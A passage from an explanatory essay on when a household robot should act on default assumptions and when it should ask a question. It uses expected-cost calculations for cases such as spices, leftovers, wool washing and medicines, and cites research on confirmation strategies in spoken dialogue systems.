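| Make our guest a drink | Ask: the guest may have an allergy | Ask: tastes differ | Ask: it has never met the guest |

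The views agree only about the plates and the guest.

### Milk, salt, wool and medicines

The robot should pour the usual amount of milk into the coffee. Starting with less is sensible with a stranger, but a user who has taken the same amount for six months would then have to ask for more every morning.

The robot can salt the soup lightly and put the salt on the table. Everyone can then add what they like, and nobody has to answer a question. This wouldn't work for bread, because nobody can salt a loaf properly once it is baked. If someone in the house is on a low-salt diet, even the recipe's amount may do harm, so the robot should ask before adding any.

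The care label describes this particular jumper, so it is better evidence than what most people do with wool. Suppose, as before, that ruining the jumper is as bad as losing 200 minutes, and that following the label ruins one jumper in a thousand. Acting then loses 0.2 minutes on average, slightly less than the 0.25 minutes a question takes. If someone has cut the label out, the robot should ask.

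When putting away medicines, the robot can rely on what it knows about the user only if it is returning a packet to the place it came from. A new prescription may need refrigeration, and the usual cabinet may be unsafe while a grandchild is visiting. The robot should ask in both situations, even if the user has kept medicines in that cabinet for years.

### Twelve jars of spices

Suppose there are twelve jars, and the most common place for spices would suit half of all users, so p = 0.5. If the robot chooses the wrong place, the user spends three minutes looking for the jars and moving them, so L = 3.

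Acting loses (1 − 0.5) × 3 = 1.5 minutes on average, and asking takes 0.25 minutes. The threshold for acting is 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92, so the robot should ask. Each jar is easy to move, but moving all twelve takes much longer than answering one question. If there were only one jar and it took 0.25 minutes to move, L would be no larger than c, and the robot should guess.

Suppose the user answers that spices go in the drawer by the cooker. When they next bring home a dozen jars, p might be 0.97. Acting then loses only 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 minutes on average, so the robot should put the jars in the drawer without asking.

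If the user is blind and finds each jar by its position, a misplaced set might take 15 minutes to sort out. The robot knows just as much about the user as before, but acting now loses 0.45 minutes on average, so it should check.

### Eight boxes of leftovers

Suppose the fridge contains four-day-old curry. The user nearly always throws food out after three days, so p = 0.95. If the robot throws out curry they planned to eat, they will have to spend 20 minutes making another lunch. Throwing it out therefore loses them an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute, so the robot should ask. If several more months of watching the user raise p to 0.99, the average loss falls to 0.2 minutes, and the robot should throw the curry out.

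The decision reverses again if the box holds stock that took two hours to make. Throwing it out then loses an average of 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 minutes, so the robot should ask even though it is 99% sure.

The number of boxes matters too. If there are eight, each worth a 20-minute lunch, a robot that considers them separately will throw them all out, because throwing out each one loses only 0.2 minutes on average. Throwing out all eight loses an average of 1.6 minutes, and the robot could cover them all with one question, such as "Shall I throw out everything from before Wednesday?" Before starting on the first item, a robot should therefore decide whether to ask about the whole job.

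Making an error more serious has a similar effect in Derner's CATWAY. When a command is either clear or unsafe, raising the loss for carrying out an unsafe command from 20 to 100 raises the probability of a clear command needed to act from 18/19 to 98/99. The conditions for refusing stay the same, so the robot asks more questions but doesn't refuse more commands.

### Stating the default and going ahead

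A robot can say "I'm putting the spices in the drawer by the cooker" and carry on unless someone stops it, instead of acting silently or asking. Designers of telephone systems call a similar technique implicit confirmation. The system mentions what it has assumed while asking its next question, as in "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" In explicit confirmation, the system asks directly whether its assumption is right.

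Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, examined how callers reacted to errors in 120 calls to Dutch train-timetable systems. The systems sometimes misheard callers and assumed by default that everyone wanted to travel that day. Callers reacted similarly to both kinds of error, which suggests that the results apply to wrong defaults as well as to speech recognition errors.

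Wrong assumptions were harder to correct after implicit confirmation. Callers replied with an average of 7.1 words, compared with 3.4 after a wrong explicit confirmation, because they had to reject the assumption as well as deal with the new question. They said nothing after three of the 29 wrong implicit confirmations and three of the 116 wrong explicit ones. Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit when there are signs of trouble.

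They excluded callers who accepted a wrong result, so their figures don't show how often callers accept errors. The dissertation *Error awareness and recovery in conversational spoken language interfaces* gives that figure for RoomLine, a telephone system for booking conference rooms.

| How RoomLine presented a wrong assumption | Corrected at once |
|---|---|
| Asked about it directly ("Did you say 10 a.m.?") | 250 of 279 (90%) |
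| Repeated it before the next question | 111 of 229 (48%) |
| Mentioned it in passing while giving results | 138 of 457 (30%) |

These rates can be used to estimate what an announcement is worth. Let a be the time it takes to listen to the announcement, and d the probability that the user stops a wrong default in time. Announcing and going ahead then has an average cost of

a + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

Suppose an announcement takes three seconds, or 0.05 minutes, and users stop the robot as often as RoomLine's callers corrected a repeated assumption, so d = 0.485. With the earlier figures for the mug and for a jumper on the default wash, both with p = 0.9, the average costs in minutes are:

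| | Act silently | Announce and go ahead | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Wool jumper | 20 | 10.35 | 0.25 |

Announcing is the best choice for the mug, but for the jumper it is hardly better than acting silently. Announcing prevents only about half the mistakes, and the remaining risk of ruining a jumper is still far too high.

RoomLine's callers mostly corrected the errors that affected their booking. Of the wrong implicit confirmations they let pass at first, 61 affected whether they could complete the booking, and they later corrected 47 of these. They corrected only two of the other 57. So people may ignore an announcement because the default doesn't matter to them, which is harmless. But although a correction that comes two minutes late can still save a booking, it may be too late to save a jumper.

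An announcement is useless if the user is out of earshot, because d is then zero. It also works badly with people who are reluctant to interrupt. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for voice application designers, warns that users may not notice an error or may be unsure how to correct it. The robot could invite corrections, but course slides from Saarland University describe a version with the line "In case of error, please correct" as "lengthy and unfriendly". A short pause before the robot starts would have a similar effect without the extra words.

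The robot must also be able to stop. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, tests whether a robot changes course when someone says "Oh wait!" just after it has picked up a drink. A robot that is already pouring the drink may not be able to change course.

RoomLine normally chose its response by confidence alone. It accepted a value if its confidence was above 0.8, confirmed it implicitly between 0.5 and 0.8, and asked for explicit confirmation below 0.5. These cutoffs wouldn't suit a household robot, because they would let it announce a hot wash instead of asking when it was only 60% sure.

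### Doing the part that every reading shares

If the guest will have either tea or coffee, the robot can boil the kettle and then ask which. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) studies a robot that plans its route through a building from spoken instructions. The paper distinguishes uncertainty about the destination, which changes the whole plan, from uncertainty about whether the robot can get past an obstacle, which matters only on some routes. With the spices, the robot can carry the bag to the kitchen and unpack it before it needs to know which shelf to use, and it may find an empty spice rack that shows where they go.

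How much the readings share depends on what the user cares about. Li and Porfirio's Distill asks users, for each action, whether they want the action itself or only its result. In their example, someone who asks a robot to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor may only care that the doctor gets it, in which case a nurse could deliver it. Likewise, a host who only wants the guest to have something to drink won't mind if the guest prefers water.

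This approach fails if the user leaves before the robot reaches the point where it has to ask. If someone says "Put the shopping away" on their way out, the robot should ask about the spices first, or they will come home to find twelve jars still on the counter. The approach can also fail when the first steps aren't needed for every possible answer, as when the robot boils the kettle and the guest wants juice.

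The robot also needs a safe place to stop. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that a robot holding an unstable object may have to reach a safe checkpoint before it speaks. When it resumes, it must apply the answer to the situation at that point. If the user has moved the pan, "Put it on the left" may no longer mean the same place.

### Offering a default to confirm

"In the drawer by the cooker?" is quicker to answer than "Where do the spices go?", as long as the suggestion is usually right. Suppose a yes-or-no question takes c₁ minutes and an open one c₂. If the user says no, the robot has to ask the open question as well, so offering a default takes c₁ + (1 − p)c₂ on average. This is less than c₂ when

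p > c₁/c₂.

If a yes-or-no question takes 5 seconds and an open question takes 15, the robot should offer a default when it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. For the blind user's spices, with p = 0.97, offering a default takes about 0.09 minutes on average, while acting has an expected loss of 0.45 minutes. Because the offer is quick, a robot that can offer defaults should check more often than one that can only ask open questions.

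Explicit confirmation improves accuracy in telephone systems, and *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* cites research in which it helped callers complete their tasks but usually made the calls longer. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when nothing had gone wrong, but explicit confirmation after an error. A robot making a familiar drink could therefore combine its defaults into one question, such as "Oat milk, no sugar, blue mug?" After a mistake, it should ask about the doubtful detail separately.

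People also differ in how much confirmation they want. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) notes that some users enjoy frequent confirmation, even when it is unnecessary, because it reassures them that the system understands. But Komatani, Ono and colleagues (2022) found in *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* that repeating one type of question annoyed users, so the wording should vary.

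When people don't understand something, they often suggest an interpretation. In an experiment in Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, human operators received the error-prone output of a speech recogniser. They tended to ask questions about the task that tested their guess about the situation, instead of saying that they hadn't understood.

An offered default can fail if the robot misunderstands the reply. After wrong explicit confirmations in the Dutch calls, only 57% of replies contained "no" or an equivalent, and 6% contained a "yes", as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". Most RoomLine callers who left a wrong explicit confirmation uncorrected were trying to change the subject. Suppose the robot's suggested wash for the jumper is wrong 10% of the time, and the robot takes one in ten replies to a wrong suggestion as agreement. It would lose 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 2 minutes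 on average, eight times as long as an open question takes. When L is this large, the robot should go ahead only after a clear yes.

If the robot has no good default, it needs to ask a question that separates the possibilities, as "Oat or dairy?" did for the coffee. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives the example "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" For the guest, "Hot or cold?" would be better than "Would you like Earl Grey?"

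Telling people what the robot is unsure about also helps. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot show people two possible movements and ask which they preferred. In one example, someone teaching the robot to carry coffee had paid little attention to how close it came to people. The robot then offered two paths that differed in that distance and told the user to focus on it. In a user study, asking about such neglected details and explaining what to look at each significantly improved what the robot learned. A robot offering two cups of tea could likewise say it is asking about the strength, so that the user doesn't choose by the cup.

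### Asking once and storing the answer

The robot should remember the answers about the spices and the coffee because it can reuse them many times. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a language model asked clarifying questions and used conversations in the robot's memory to fill in details that depended on preference. A stored answer is little use for a guest who visits once, or after the user's preference has changed.

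It can be hard for a robot to tell whether an answer is meant to last. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* raises this problem for physical guidance: a person who moves the robot's arm could be rescuing it once or showing it a correction to reuse. If a user guides the robot to put the medicines on a high shelf while a grandchild is visiting, they may want them back in the cabinet after the visit. The robot could find out in a few seconds by asking, "Just for today?"

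A limit on questions might encourage a robot to use its memory. He and colleagues told some of their simulated robots about relevant earlier events, the number of questions asked so far and the daily limit. But if every question counts equally, a robot that used up its questions on spices in the morning would have to guess about the medicines in the evening. The limit should therefore not apply when a wrong guess would be a serious mistake.

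### Which gaps to fill and which to ask about

| What the command leaves open | Usual response | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| The place for something whose companions already have one | Put it with them | The robot chose that place itself, or the object needs special storage |
| The place for a whole batch, with empty shelves | Ask once for the batch | There is only one object, or the user has already shown where such things go |
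| An amount that the user can easily add to | Start with less, or pour the known amount | The user can't add more later, or a diet makes even a little harmful |
| How to treat something that has instructions | Follow them | They are missing, unreadable or contradicted by the user's habit |
| What to throw away | Ask once about everything | The food has plainly spoiled, or the user has a firm rule and little is at stake |
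| Where to put medicines | Ask | The robot is returning a packet to the place it came from, and nothing in the house has changed |
| What a guest would like | Ask the guest | The guest has already said, or the robot remembers from an earlier visit |

A robot can fill some of these gaps on its first day, because the evidence is in the cupboard or on the label. It should fill others only after it has learned the user's habits. As it learns, it can mostly stop asking about places and familiar amounts and act on defaults instead. It should keep asking for longer before it throws things away or handles medicines, because even a small chance of error matters there.

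If the robot should ask but nobody is home, it can leave most of these jobs until someone returns. It can leave the jumper in the basket, for example. But it should put a new medicine that needs refrigeration in the fridge right away, as the label directs, and tell the user where it is as soon as they come in.
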